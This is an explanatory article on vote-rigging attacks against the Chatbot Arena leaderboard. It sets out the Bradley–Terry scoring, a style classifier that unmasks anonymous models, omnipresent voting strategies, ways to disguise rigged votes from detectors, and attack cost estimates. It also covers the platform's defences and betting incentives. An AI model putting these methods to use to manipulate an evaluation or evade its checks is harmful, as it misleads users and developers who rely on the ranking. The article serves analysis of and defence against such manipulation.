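# Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena: the 2025 paper, its evidence and the platform's response

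## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Millions of these choices make up the best-known ranking of language models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that dishonest voters could push a chosen model up the ranking. Because the site calculates all its scores jointly from all its votes, even a vote on two other models can help the chosen one. In simulations built on about 1.7 million real past votes, the team moved its chosen models up the ranking with only hundreds of rigged votes.

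Rui Min, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, did the work as an intern at Sea AI Lab, the research lab of the Singapore technology company Sea. Tianyu Pang, Chao Du, Qian Liu and Min Lin worked at the same lab, and Minhao Cheng worked at Pennsylvania State University. They posted the paper on 29 January 2025, presented it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in Vancouver that July, and released a revised version in August.

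The platform has had several names. LMSYS, the research collective that launched the ranking in 2023, moved it to lmarena.ai in 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). In April 2025 the people running it set up a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026.

### A battle, step by step

The procedure has changed little since the launch. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, in any language, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with the same pair until one looks better, and then votes. In the version that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, voters who can't choose can click "tie" or "both are bad." They can also leave without voting. After a vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated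 in November 2026, still gives the same sequence.

Chiang and colleagues weighted the random draw towards pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty, so that close rivals met more often and the ranking settled with fewer votes.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names because voters who could see them would partly be voting for a brand. Arena's *FAQ* gives fairness and the removal of bias as the reasons, and the site counts only votes cast before the names appear. Voters could get round this by asking a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations containing the name of a model or company, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI." The filter doesn't stop voters from recognising a model by its writing style. Anonymity therefore guards mainly against honest bias, and it protects against cheating only to the extent that the models are hard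 to tell apart.

Min and colleagues point to the "substantial promotional benefits" of a high rank as a motive for cheating. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, for example, one newsletter's report carried the headline *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. LMArena has told its users that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which models they release, though its business depends on the leaderboard, so it has an interest in saying so. AI Directory, citing TechCrunch, reports that the ranking can also influence funding, launch dates and marketing. That claim is second-hand but plausible, because a place near the top gives a company free advertising from a source that looks neutral.

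### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Models on Chatbot Arena don't all face the same opponents, so ranking them by win percentage would favor those with weaker opponents. The site needs a score that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

At first it borrowed one from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of that May, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes using the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

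P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 raises it to 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it odds of ten to one. The base of 10 and the scale of 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess.

The online version of Elo adjusts both models' ratings after each battle. It subtracts the predicted result from the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a constant called K, and adds that to the old rating. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena code that sets K to 4 and starts every model at 1,000. With that K, if two models with equal ratings meet and one wins, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2.

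This makes the order of the games matter, because recent results weigh more than old ones. That suits chess because players improve and decline. As Michigan Engineering (2025) put it, their matches have a logical order, whereas AI models don't change between releases. On the Arena, the order mostly added noise. LMSYS noticed that the ratings fluctuated, tried adjusting K, and eventually recalculated them over 1,000 shuffled orders of the same votes.

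In December 2023, Chatbot Arena replaced online Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. LMSYS's announcement, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), gave two reasons. The site has the complete history of battles, so it doesn't need to update scores one game at a time, and most models don't change over time. The formula for the chance of winning stayed the same, but the site now finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once, regardless of their order.

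The best scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. The fit finds them by minimizing an average penalty over all the votes. The penalty for each vote is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the scores implied for the voter's choice, so it is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. Statisticians call this penalty binary cross-entropy. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

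LMSYS found nearly the same ranking under both methods. The switch mainly improved the error margins, which were now wider for new models with few votes. The assumption that models don't change caused a problem, because companies can alter a hosted model without telling anybody. LMSYS therefore began to list dated versions separately, and the scores of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differed by 49 points (1,201 and 1,152).

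LMArena long kept using the word "Elo" in its FAQ after it had replaced the online Elo algorithm with a Bradley–Terry fit. Min and colleagues also write of the "Elo rating mechanism", although they exploit the Bradley–Terry fit. The difference matters for their argument. Under online Elo, a vote between models A and B immediately changes only their two ratings, although the change can affect other ratings through later battles. Under Bradley–Terry, the site calculates all the scores together, so each new vote can change any model's score.

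The site's calculation has more parts than the version in the rigging paper. Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote so that pairs of models that the site matched often would not dominate the result, whereas Min and colleagues write the fit as an unweighted average. *Arena-Rank*, the code LMArena released in December 2025, also reweights votes, to treat models with fewer battles fairly. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added corrections for two biases in a new stream of votes, one of them a preference for whichever answer appeared on the left. All these versions still fit the models' scores jointly, which an attacker relies on.

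### How a vote moves a model that isn't there

In a simple example with three models, the attacker wants to promote model T (the target). The other two models are A and B. T has won 60 of its 100 battles against B, and A has won 62 of its 100 against B. T and A have never been compared directly.

Rearranged, the win formula gives the gap between two scores as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of wins divided by losses. T's 60–40 record against B puts it 70 points above B, and A's 62–38 record against B puts it 85 points above B. A therefore ranks first and T second, though nobody has compared them directly and B is the only link between them.

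Now add votes for B over A, and leave T out of it.

| Votes added for B over A | A's record against B | A's lead over B | T's lead over B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62–38 | 85 | 70 | A |
| 3 | 62–41 | 72 | 70 | A |
| 4 | 62–42 | 68 | 70 | T |

Three votes are not enough to put T first. The fourth moves A below T, so T ranks first without having answered a single question. T's lead over B is still 70 points.

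On the real leaderboard, most models have faced many others, so votes on battles between other models also change the target's own score. Suppose T and A had also fought 100 battles and won 50 each. No set of scores can match all three records exactly, so the fitted scores fall in between, with T 75.4 points above B and A 80.1 above B. Adding the same four votes for B over A lowers A's lead over B to 68.6 points and T's to 69.5. T still takes first place, but its lead over B has shrunk by about six points. If B had been close behind T, the votes could have done T more harm than good. Votes on battles that don't include the target can hurt it as well as help it, so an attacker has to choose them with some care.

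The number of votes needed to change the ranking also depends on how long the records are. Four are enough here because the records in the table are very short. If each record were a hundred times longer, with the same win rates, it would take 334.

Min and colleagues give what they call an informal proof that every vote affects every model's score. Suppose somebody votes for model A over model B, which changes the fitted scores of both. The site can draw any pair of models, so a large enough record will contain at least one battle between a third model, T, and either A or B. T's score therefore depends on A's or B's, so it changes too.

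This is nearly right, but it applies to the gaps between scores rather than the scores themselves. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Chiang and colleagues note that adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so they set one model's score to zero. If that model is B, T scores 70 both before and after the four votes in the table above. But a vote for B over A changes the gap between A and B, so the gap between T and at least one of them must change too. Only the gaps matter to an attacker, because they determine the ranking.

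The more serious limit of the proof is that a vote can change a model's score without changing its rank. In the paper's definition, a model's rank is one plus the number of models with higher scores, so it stays the same until one score passes another. The first three votes in the table changed the gap between T and A but not their order. The proof doesn't establish how far one vote moves a score, or in which direction. With millions of votes on record, the change is usually a tiny fraction of a point.

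How much that protects the ranking depends on how close the models' scores are. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The first-place model led the second by 7 points, which by the win formula means it would win about 51% of their battles. The models in sixth to tenth place were within three points of one another. When scores are this close, a very small change in score can alter a model's rank, and some of these changes will come from ordinary noise.

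Arena has also changed how it ranks models. Chiang and colleagues placed one model above another only if its whole margin of error lay higher, so two close models could share a rank, and one might have narrowly overtaken the other without changing the ranking. Arena now gives every model a unique rank by raw score, as Min and colleagues do, and shows beside it the range of ranks that the margins of error allow. A model that passes its neighbour by a fraction of a point now moves up a place, even if their ranges overlap almost completely.

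## The rigging strategies and what the simulations found

Chatbot Arena discards votes cast after it reveals the models' names, so an attacker first has to identify which model wrote each answer. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, starting from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They put 4,000 questions to each of 25 chatbots, nearly all of them small open models, and trained the classifier to match each answer to the model that wrote it. One version was trained on answers to questions from Quora, and another on answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations a five-year-old could follow. The team dropped very short answers, and removed headers, bold type and bullet points so that the classifier had to rely on the wording. Training took a few hours on two high-end graphics chips.

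On questions that were not in its training data, the classifier picked the right model for 79% of answers, compared with 4% for random guessing. The right model was among its top five candidates 97% of the time. Halving the number of training questions reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Each battle has two answers, so if the classifier's errors are independent, it identifies both models correctly in about 62% of battles. Some errors won't matter, because an attacker who mistakes one version of a model for another with a similar score would probably have cast the same vote.

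The team also tested the classifier on answers from the Arena itself, using the site's side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the two models. It correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 answers to new questions. This suggests that the Arena's own settings don't disguise a model's style, which would help an attacker. But the test covered only three models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B), and the classifier had to choose among only 25, while the leaderboard had more than 190 at the time, many of them closely related.

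An attacker who only needs to recognise one model has an easier job. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, including three of the people who ran Chatbot Arena, studied this task in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models, counted how often each word appeared in each answer, and trained a standard statistical classifier on the counts to tell whether an answer came from the target. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time. Maths, coding and non-English prompts worked most reliably. Even a classifier that used only the length of the answer did well above chance.

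### Voting only when the target appears

The obvious way to cheat is to wait for the target model to appear and vote for it. Min and colleagues call this target-only rigging and use it as the baseline for their own methods.

An attacker who rigs only the battles that include the target model has to wait for them. With 190 models drawn uniformly, a given model appears in 2 out of 190 battles, or about 1%. In the other 99%, the attacker can abstain, declare ties, vote at random or vote as an ordinary user would. Abstaining and voting normally worked best in the simulations. Ties and random votes made the rigging somewhat less effective, probably because they make unequal models look equal and so raise the ratings of the weakest ones, including some that had been safely below the target.

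The 1% figure assumes that the site draws all models equally often, which it doesn't. Huang and colleagues note that newly released models are more likely to appear. A company has the most to gain from a high rank at launch, so target-only rigging would waste fewer battles when someone is most likely to try it. Min and colleagues tested targets that appear less often than average, but not more often.

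### Voting in every battle

Omnipresent rigging also uses the other 99% of battles, in which the target model doesn't appear. As the three-model example showed, an attacker can raise the target's ranking by voting for the right model in a battle between two others.

Omni-BT picks it by brute force. The attacker takes the full record of past votes, adds the votes already rigged, and recalculates the leaderboard for each option in the new battle: A wins, B wins, a tie, or no vote. The best option is the one that maximises

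r(T) − r(N)

where r is the Bradley–Terry score, T is the target and N is the model one place above it. Once T passes N, the next model up becomes the new N. Min and colleagues also tried maximising r(T) alone, and the target rose more slowly and less steadily. This makes sense, because a higher score is no use if the rival's score rises with it.

Omni-On is for an attacker who has only the published scores. It uses the old online Elo update to estimate how a vote would move the two models in the battle, then picks the vote that maximises

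P(T beats A) + P(T beats B)

Suppose the target has 1,100 points, A has 1,110 and B has 1,300. With K set to 4, a vote for B adds one point to B's score and takes one from A's. This raises the target's chance of beating A by 0.14 percentage points and lowers its chance of beating B by 0.11. The sum of the two chances rises, so the attacker votes for B. The change in A's score has the larger effect because win probabilities change fastest when two scores are close. When updates are small and the battle is between two other models, the attacker therefore votes against whichever model is nearer to the target in score.

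This is crude because it pushes down a model just below the target as readily as one just above, and extending a lead the target already has doesn't improve its rank. The online updates are also unreliable over long runs. When the team fed each estimated change back into the scores before the next vote, Omni-On did worse than target-only rigging with abstentions, so they left the published scores fixed.

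### What the attacks gained in simulation

The team ran simulations and cast no votes on the live site. They used 90% of the 1.7 million published votes, which cover 129 models, as the existing record, and the rest to represent other people's votes. Then they added rigged votes and recalculated the ranking.

The conditions of the basic test favor the attacker, who knows the models' names and has the full voting record. Models are drawn uniformly, and no one else votes. The six target models had an average rank of 92, which did not change without rigging. The table gives the average number of places they gained. The second column follows from the uniform draw, which gives each model a 2-in-129 chance of appearing.

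| Battles entered | Battles with the target (expected) | Target-only, otherwise abstaining | Omni-BT | Omni-On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 78 | +1 | +5 | +5 |
| 10,000 | 155 | +3 | +6 | +6 |
| 20,000 | 310 | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| 30,000 | 465 | +7 | +14 | +14 |
| 50,000 | 775 | +13 | +22 | +21 |

With 20,000 battles, omnipresent rigging gained twice as many places as the two best target-only variants, abstaining and voting normally, which gained five each.

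The team then removed the attacker's advantages one at a time. One test excluded the target model from all battles. Omni-BT still raised the target five places and Omni-On six, while target-only rigging left its rank unchanged or lowered it. This is the paper's best evidence for its central idea, because the gains came entirely from votes on other models.

Hiding the models' names in half the battles cut Omni-BT's gain to four places and Omni-On's to six. Omni-On held up better because its later choices don't depend on earlier mistakes. Adding 100,000 votes from other users made almost no difference because those votes came from the same historical record as the rest and mostly repeated information already reflected in the leaderboard. Omni-BT still gained ten places, and Omni-On gained eight.

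### Smaller gains near the top

The ten-place gains went mostly to models far down the list. Min and colleagues repeated the basic test on 22 models that Huang and colleagues had used, eleven of them in the top 20. The average gain fell to about two places for both omnipresent methods, compared with about one for target-only rigging. GPT-4o mini stayed fourth under every method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from fifth to fourth, and no model reached first place. Gemma 2 9B, which was in both groups of models and ranked 33rd, gained one place with Omni-BT and none with Omni-On.

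Some individual results were also erratic, which the averages don't show. Omni-On raised one version of GPT-4 from twelfth to fifth, while Omni-BT, which uses more information, left it at twelfth.

Part of the reason is that leading models usually have more votes, and a rigged vote changes a model's rating much less when the model already has many. In the data that Huang and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703 votes and the last-placed model, LLaMA 13B, had 2,443. This matters for judging the threat because most of the leaderboard's promotional value is at the top. A company would surely pay more to go from second to first than from 92nd to 82nd, but the paper's headline results concern moves of the latter kind.

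### The 25-model case

Min and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case, in which the attacker has to rely on the classifier, doesn't know how the site draws its pairs, and competes with other voters. They limited the leaderboard to about 23,000 English-language votes and the 25 models the classifier could recognise.

Omni-BT raised the four target models by about five places on average, and Omni-On by about three. Target-only rigging raised them by about two, even though the team let it recognise the target perfectly. Vicuna 7B rose the most, from 21st to 12th with Omni-BT. The omnipresent methods also stayed ahead of target-only rigging when the team used questions outside the training set, and when they added five models that the classifier had not been trained on.

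The researchers also attacked a second version of the ranking, which corrects for the length of answers and is meant to be fairer. Models gained about four places on average. Vicuna rose by up to 13 places and was easier to promote than in the uncorrected ranking.

The record here is about a seventieth the size of the full one, so each rigged vote carries far more weight and these gains don't predict what an attacker would achieve on the real site. The team describes the attacker in this case as having only the published scores, but Omni-BT needs the votes themselves. The relevant result for such an attacker is Omni-On's three-place gain. An attacker on the real site could have used Omni-BT to the extent that the platform kept publishing its votes, as it did for the data in this study.

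### Are hundreds of votes enough?

The abstract says that omnipresent rigging can improve a model's ranking with "only hundreds of new votes," and the summary for general readers on the ICML site repeats the figure. The paper's text and tables don't support this, since they contain no run with only hundreds of rigged votes in total. The smallest total they give is 5,000, which produced an average gain of five places, or about 1,000 votes per place. The demonstration on the paper's first page used about 27,000 votes to raise Phi-3-small by 15 places.

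A few hundred votes could well move some model by one place, because neighbours on the leaderboard sometimes have nearly equal scores. They might also have been enough in the 25-model case, where the record was so short, but the text doesn't give the number of votes the team rigged there. The claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't report it as a result, and "thousands" would describe the published runs better.

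The figure of "hundreds" of votes fits the strategy that the paper calls inefficient. An attacker who enters 20,000 battles and votes only when the target model appears will cast about 310 votes. In the basic test, this gained five places, or roughly 60 votes per place. Omni-BT, an omnipresent strategy, gained ten places with up to 20,000 votes, or as many as 2,000 per place. Omnipresent rigging therefore takes fewer battles per place gained but requires far more dishonest votes.

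Huang and colleagues avoid this confusion by counting votes and interactions separately. A vote is a choice the attacker submits, and an interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, with or without a vote. Their attacker uses target-only rigging and abstains when the target model is not in the battle.

| Move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
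| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Gaining one place near the top takes a few hundred votes, which take 18,000 prompts to collect. Both numbers are approximate because the simulation checked the ranking only once every 1,000 interactions. The figure of 322 votes also seems to exclude votes cast by mistake. Huang and colleagues assume that their detector wrongly flags another model 5% of the time, which over 18,000 battles would add roughly 900 votes or more for the wrong models. The platform would still see these votes, although they would be scattered across the leaderboard and largely cancel out.

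Min and colleagues say in a footnote that their "votes" are interactions in this sense. Once the units match, the two papers' results are fairly close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth in both, after about 20,000 battles with omnipresent rigging in one paper and 18,000 with target-only rigging in the other. For that model, at least, using the more sophisticated omnipresent strategy made little difference.

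### Simulated places and displayed places

Both simulations ranked models by their raw scores. When the papers came out in January 2025, the site still used margins of error in its ranking, as Chiang and colleagues describe, so a target that narrowly overtook the model above it in the simulation might not have moved up on the site.

Even with these margins, a target model with a rising score would have gained a place each time the top of its margin reached the bottom of another model's, which can happen well before its score catches up. Rigging could therefore have produced larger or smaller jumps on the site than in the simulations, and neither paper measured them.

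The gap between the simulations and the live site widened in July 2025, when the platform changed how it weighted battles. According to Arena's changelog, this made the margins wider and ties more common. The gap mostly closed with the switch to ranking by raw score, which LMArena announced on 14 November 2025.

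## Defences against rigged votes and what the platform did

The simulations included no defences against the attackers, but the operator of a real site can discard dishonest votes or make them so expensive to cast that rigging isn't worthwhile. Min and colleagues tested three ways of discarding votes. Huang and colleagues mostly studied the second approach, working out how several common security measures would raise an attacker's costs.

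### Finding the dishonest votes

The simplest rule suspends users who make the same choice many battles in a row, ignoring their next 200 votes. Min and colleagues tested it on attackers who vote only when the target model appears and abstain otherwise. It removed 80% of their gain, even when it allowed 100 identical choices before a suspension. With 129 models in the draw, the chance that the target is absent from 100 battles in a row is about one in five, so these attackers soon break the rule. But they can easily avoid suspension by occasionally voting in other battles.

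A second method, which Huang and colleagues designed and Min and colleagues reused, compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. It multiplies the probabilities that an ordinary user would have cast each of the user's votes, then simulates many ordinary users with the same number of votes. If fewer than 1% of the simulated records are as improbable as the user's, the site treats the user as malicious.

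This defence worked against attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, and against Omni-BT in its basic form. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to vote as an ordinary user would in those battles. This disguise doesn't weaken a target-only attack, because voting normally works as well as abstaining. Omni-BT attackers could usually avoid detection by mixing in some ordinary votes, which weakened their attack only slightly. Omni-On was hard to detect even without a disguise.

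The test also needs a reasonable number of votes from each user. The 1.67 million votes that Huang and colleagues used came from 477,322 users, or about 3.5 votes each. An attacker with enough accounts could cast equally few votes from each one. A 1% threshold will also flag about one honest user in a hundred, which would be nearly 4,800 people in that dataset.

Huang and colleagues suggest a way to catch attackers who use the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters. The site could add random noise to the scores before publishing them, then look for votes that reproduce the noise. In their simulation, more noise made attackers easier to catch but also distorted the public ranking. Leading models are now a few points apart, so even a little noise would reorder them. The method also depends on keeping the true scores secret, and anyone with the full voting record could recalculate them.

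The third method that Min and colleagues tested filters individual votes, regardless of who cast them. The site discards a vote if the losing model had more than a certain chance of winning, based on the existing scores. The table gives the average number of places gained under this filter. The first row repeats the basic test with 20,000 battles, and the second column follows from the win formula.

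| Discard an upset if the favourite's chance was above | Score gap at that chance | Target-only, otherwise abstaining | Omni-BT | Omni-On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| 90% | 382 | +5 | +10 | +9 |
| 80% | 241 | +5 | +8 | +9 |
| 70% | 147 | +3 | +6 | +7 |

Even at its strictest setting, the filter left the omnipresent methods with more than half their gains. That setting would also discard many honest votes. If two models are 150 points apart, the weaker one should win about 30% of their battles, and the filter would delete all of those wins. The filter would do very little near the top of the leaderboard, because no result between two closely matched models is improbable enough to discard.

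### Making the attack expensive

Huang and colleagues doubt that any site could stop an attacker with unlimited money, who could simply hire people to vote. They therefore judge most defences by how much they add to the bill:

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The detector is the classifier that recognises the target model.

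Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action is nearly free, so almost all of the cost is for the detector. At the prices of the time, collecting the 50 answers to each prompt cost at most 13 cents per commercial model and 5 cents per open one. For ten commercial and twenty open models, that would come to about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts in the study. This is a baseline for measuring the defences, not the real price of an attack on Chatbot Arena, which had always had some protection against bots.

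Requiring a login raises the cost per account, because each fake user needs an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Honest users already have these. Huang and colleagues call a login requirement the most effective way to raise that cost, but warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

Requiring a login works best with a rate limit, which caps the number of interactions per account. In the paper's simulation, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to fourth took about 18,000 interactions. That would require 180 accounts with a limit of 100 interactions each, or 1,800 accounts with a limit of ten. A tight limit would also restrict the site's most active honest voters. Arena still tells visitors in its FAQ that they can submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

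The site can also make each action cost the attacker money. If it requires a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from bots, the attacker has to pay a solving service's fee for each action. Huang and colleagues think it may be more effective to reject previously used prompts or give votes on them less weight. They train each detector on models' answers to one particular prompt, so an attacker who needs a new prompt for every battle also has to train a new detector each time. At $2.20 per prompt, 18,000 interactions would cost about $39,600, and the 206,000 interactions it took to move Claude from fifth to first would cost about $453,000.

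### A detector that works on new prompts

The $39,600 estimate assumes that every new prompt needs a new detector. But Min and colleagues' classifier learns each model's general style, so it works on questions outside its training data without retraining.

This greatly weakens the unique-prompt defence. At the prices and answer length that Huang and colleagues assume, collecting the classifier's 100,000 training answers would cost between $92 and $256, depending on the mix of open and commercial models. Covering all 190 models then on the leaderboard would cost less than $2,000. Training takes a few more hours on rented chips. After that, the attacker only has to find a question for each new prompt, and public datasets contain plenty.

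The defence still has some value. The classifier was 79% accurate, well below the other detector's 95%, and it was distinguishing between only 25 models. Mistakes may not matter much, though. When Huang and colleagues lowered their detector's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the votes needed to raise LLaMA 13B by 50 places increased only from 1,246 to 1,383, but they didn't test accuracy as low as 79%. An attacker would also have to keep retraining the classifier, since Arena added five models to its text leaderboard in October 2026 alone.

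A company promoting its own model doesn't need a classifier to recognise that model's answers. Huang and colleagues point out that it could log every answer the model gives through its servers and check the Arena's answers against the log. It could also train the model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text or to respond distinctively to a secret phrase. Such a company has one of the strongest motives to cheat, but unique prompts would add almost nothing to its costs. Account limits would still affect it, because it would need as many battles as anyone else.

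### The platform's response

Huang and three colleagues told the Chatbot Arena team in August 2024 that they could identify anonymous models. The two groups began meeting regularly, and three members of the Arena team became coauthors. The platform supplied the simulation software, and its staff suggested studying defences and designing a test for malicious voters. Min and colleagues reported their own findings to the platform in September 2024.

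When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* came out in January 2025, the platform already had bot protection from the internet security company Cloudflare, rate limits and some detection of malicious users. It was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. In a note included in the paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

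That note is weak evidence that nobody had tried. The platform would not notice an attack whose voting patterns escaped the likelihood test, and it had an obvious interest in reassuring its users. The platform's staff who worked on the paper knew which defences existed and could make sure the simulation resembled the real ranking, but they were also helping to assess their own product. Still, they put their names to a paper that called the leaderboard potentially vulnerable.

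LMArena doesn't appear to have publicly answered Min and colleagues' paper by name, although it rebutted another critical paper in detail in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its work with Huang and colleagues addressed many of the same problems, because both attacks depend on identifying models and entering thousands of battles. But defences that look for people favouring one model are poorly suited to omnipresent rigging, in which most votes don't involve the target model.

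Little public information is available about the current defences. In a version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from around mid-2025, since replaced, LMArena named its two main security concerns as floods of traffic meant to take the site down and Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. The company was still planning to add "statistical methods and optional user login systems." Because an attacker can choose not to log in, an optional login does little to stop rigging unless the site discounts votes from people who haven't logged in.

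The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has no section on security. It allows the company to adjust how often it selects each model for "leaderboard integrity," but doesn't define the phrase. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters for poor-quality votes and leaked model names more consistently. The rankings barely moved, and the company didn't present the change as a measure against rigging.

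In a 2026 job advert, reposted on a recruitment site, Arena sought an engineer to detect bots, coordinated voting and manipulation of the ratings. The job included building tools such as rate limits and shadowbans, which let a user keep voting while the site quietly ignores the votes. The advert suggests that Arena takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that these tools exist or work. Platforms also have good reason to keep their defences secret, since the details would help attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how hard the leaderboard is to rig today.

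### Should the platform publish its votes?

The argument over secrecy also covers the votes, because an attacker needs the full voting record to use Omni-BT, and anyone who wants to check the ranking needs it too.

Under its May 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) released 20% of its vote data, with the prompts and answers. It held back the rest so that developers couldn't tune their models to the benchmark, and didn't give vote rigging as a reason. Min and colleagues still got about 1.7 million votes, without the conversations, from a public notebook and ran Omni-BT on them.

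LMArena then promised that from 1 July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Later that month it released a dataset of about 140,000 conversations and votes collected between 17 April and 25 July, which it described in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. LMArena presented the dataset as a sample of recent battles, and it has less than a tenth as many votes as the older notebook held. When LMArena released its ranking code that December, the example still used the July dataset.

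By 30 April 2026, the company had dropped the promise. In its policy of that date, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena offers only "a fraction" of its data, and the current policy has the same wording. Arena still says in both versions that anyone can audit the leaderboard. An outsider with the code and a sample of votes can check that the method works as described, but can't confirm the scores on the site.

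Withholding the votes gives some protection against rigging, but probably not much, because Omni-On achieved most of Omni-BT's gains using only the published scores.

The full record would also have been less useful to auditors than it sounds. LMArena promised the models' names and the votes, which are enough to recalculate the ranking but don't show who cast each vote. To find a Sybil attack, an auditor would want to know which votes came from the same account or network. The July dataset groups votes by session, which helps a little, but an attacker can start a new session at any time. Publishing everything would mainly guard against errors or favouritism by the platform, which seems worth the modest help it would give attackers.

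### Betting on the leaderboard

Companies can profit from a false ranking, and so can traders on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Some of these contracts depend on the Arena. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* lists one on whether Google would have the top Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2025. That contract attracted about $6 million in trading from 12,396 traders.

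By March 2025, a Reddit user had claimed to have made money by betting on the leaderboard and then rigging the votes. The surviving account comes from other users' comments, which put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. One of them mentions bets on two markets. LMArena disputed the claim. Commenters quote it as saying that a Python script would not be enough to beat its protections, and that an attacker might not notice that the site was filtering out the votes. The original post then disappeared, and one commenter said LMArena had requested its removal.

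The claim remains unproven, as neither side is known to have produced evidence that outsiders could check. A winning bet could come from a rigged leaderboard or a lucky guess. LMArena's statement, as quoted, described its defences in general and didn't establish that the platform had found and discarded this user's votes.

In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving the leading model down to second place took 557 votes and 35,000 interactions. A script entering one battle a minute would need about 24 days. If every battle required a new prompt and a new detector, the attack would cost $77,000, and the attacker would lose money even with a $15,000 win. With a reusable classifier and weak limits on accounts, the attack could have made a profit.

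There is still a financial incentive to rig votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract that will pay out on whichever company leads the Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Castle sells protection against bots, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it concedes that neither rigging paper establishes what an attack would cost today. In an informal test, Castle found that Gemini and Claude often answered the same kind of question in recognisably different ways. It also notes that the site names both models after every vote, which gives an attacker examples to learn from.

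Castle's most useful point is that the timing of corrections matters. In June 2026, a burst of artificial streams briefly took a song to the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the prediction market Kalshi had already paid out on the uncorrected chart. Nobody has publicly proved that a trader was behind the streams. Similarly, if the company behind the Arena discarded rigged votes only after a market's deadline, the ranking would recover but an attacker who had bet on it could keep the winnings.

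## The wider dispute over the leaderboard

The ranking can mislead even if every vote is honest, because some voters are careless and companies choose which versions of their models to enter and how many. Defences against dishonest voters do little about either problem.

### Careless votes and near-ties

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models and replaced some with random ones to simulate bored visitors clicking without reading. When they replaced 10% of the votes, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st.

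Random votes favour no model and mostly make records look more even, so a 100-point lead shrinks to about 90 if 10% of the votes are random. Models change places largely through luck. Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes, then rose five with 10%. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so their scores were easy to disturb. When the same share of votes favoured one chosen model, luck mattered less, and each of the three rose in its own test, with Mistral 7B climbing from 36th to 29th.

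Careless votes are hard to filter out because careful voters disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. Their agreement never rose above 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A platform that discarded votes for disagreeing with the majority would lose many honest ones, and an attacker could make rigged votes look like honest disagreement by asking questions with no clear best answer.

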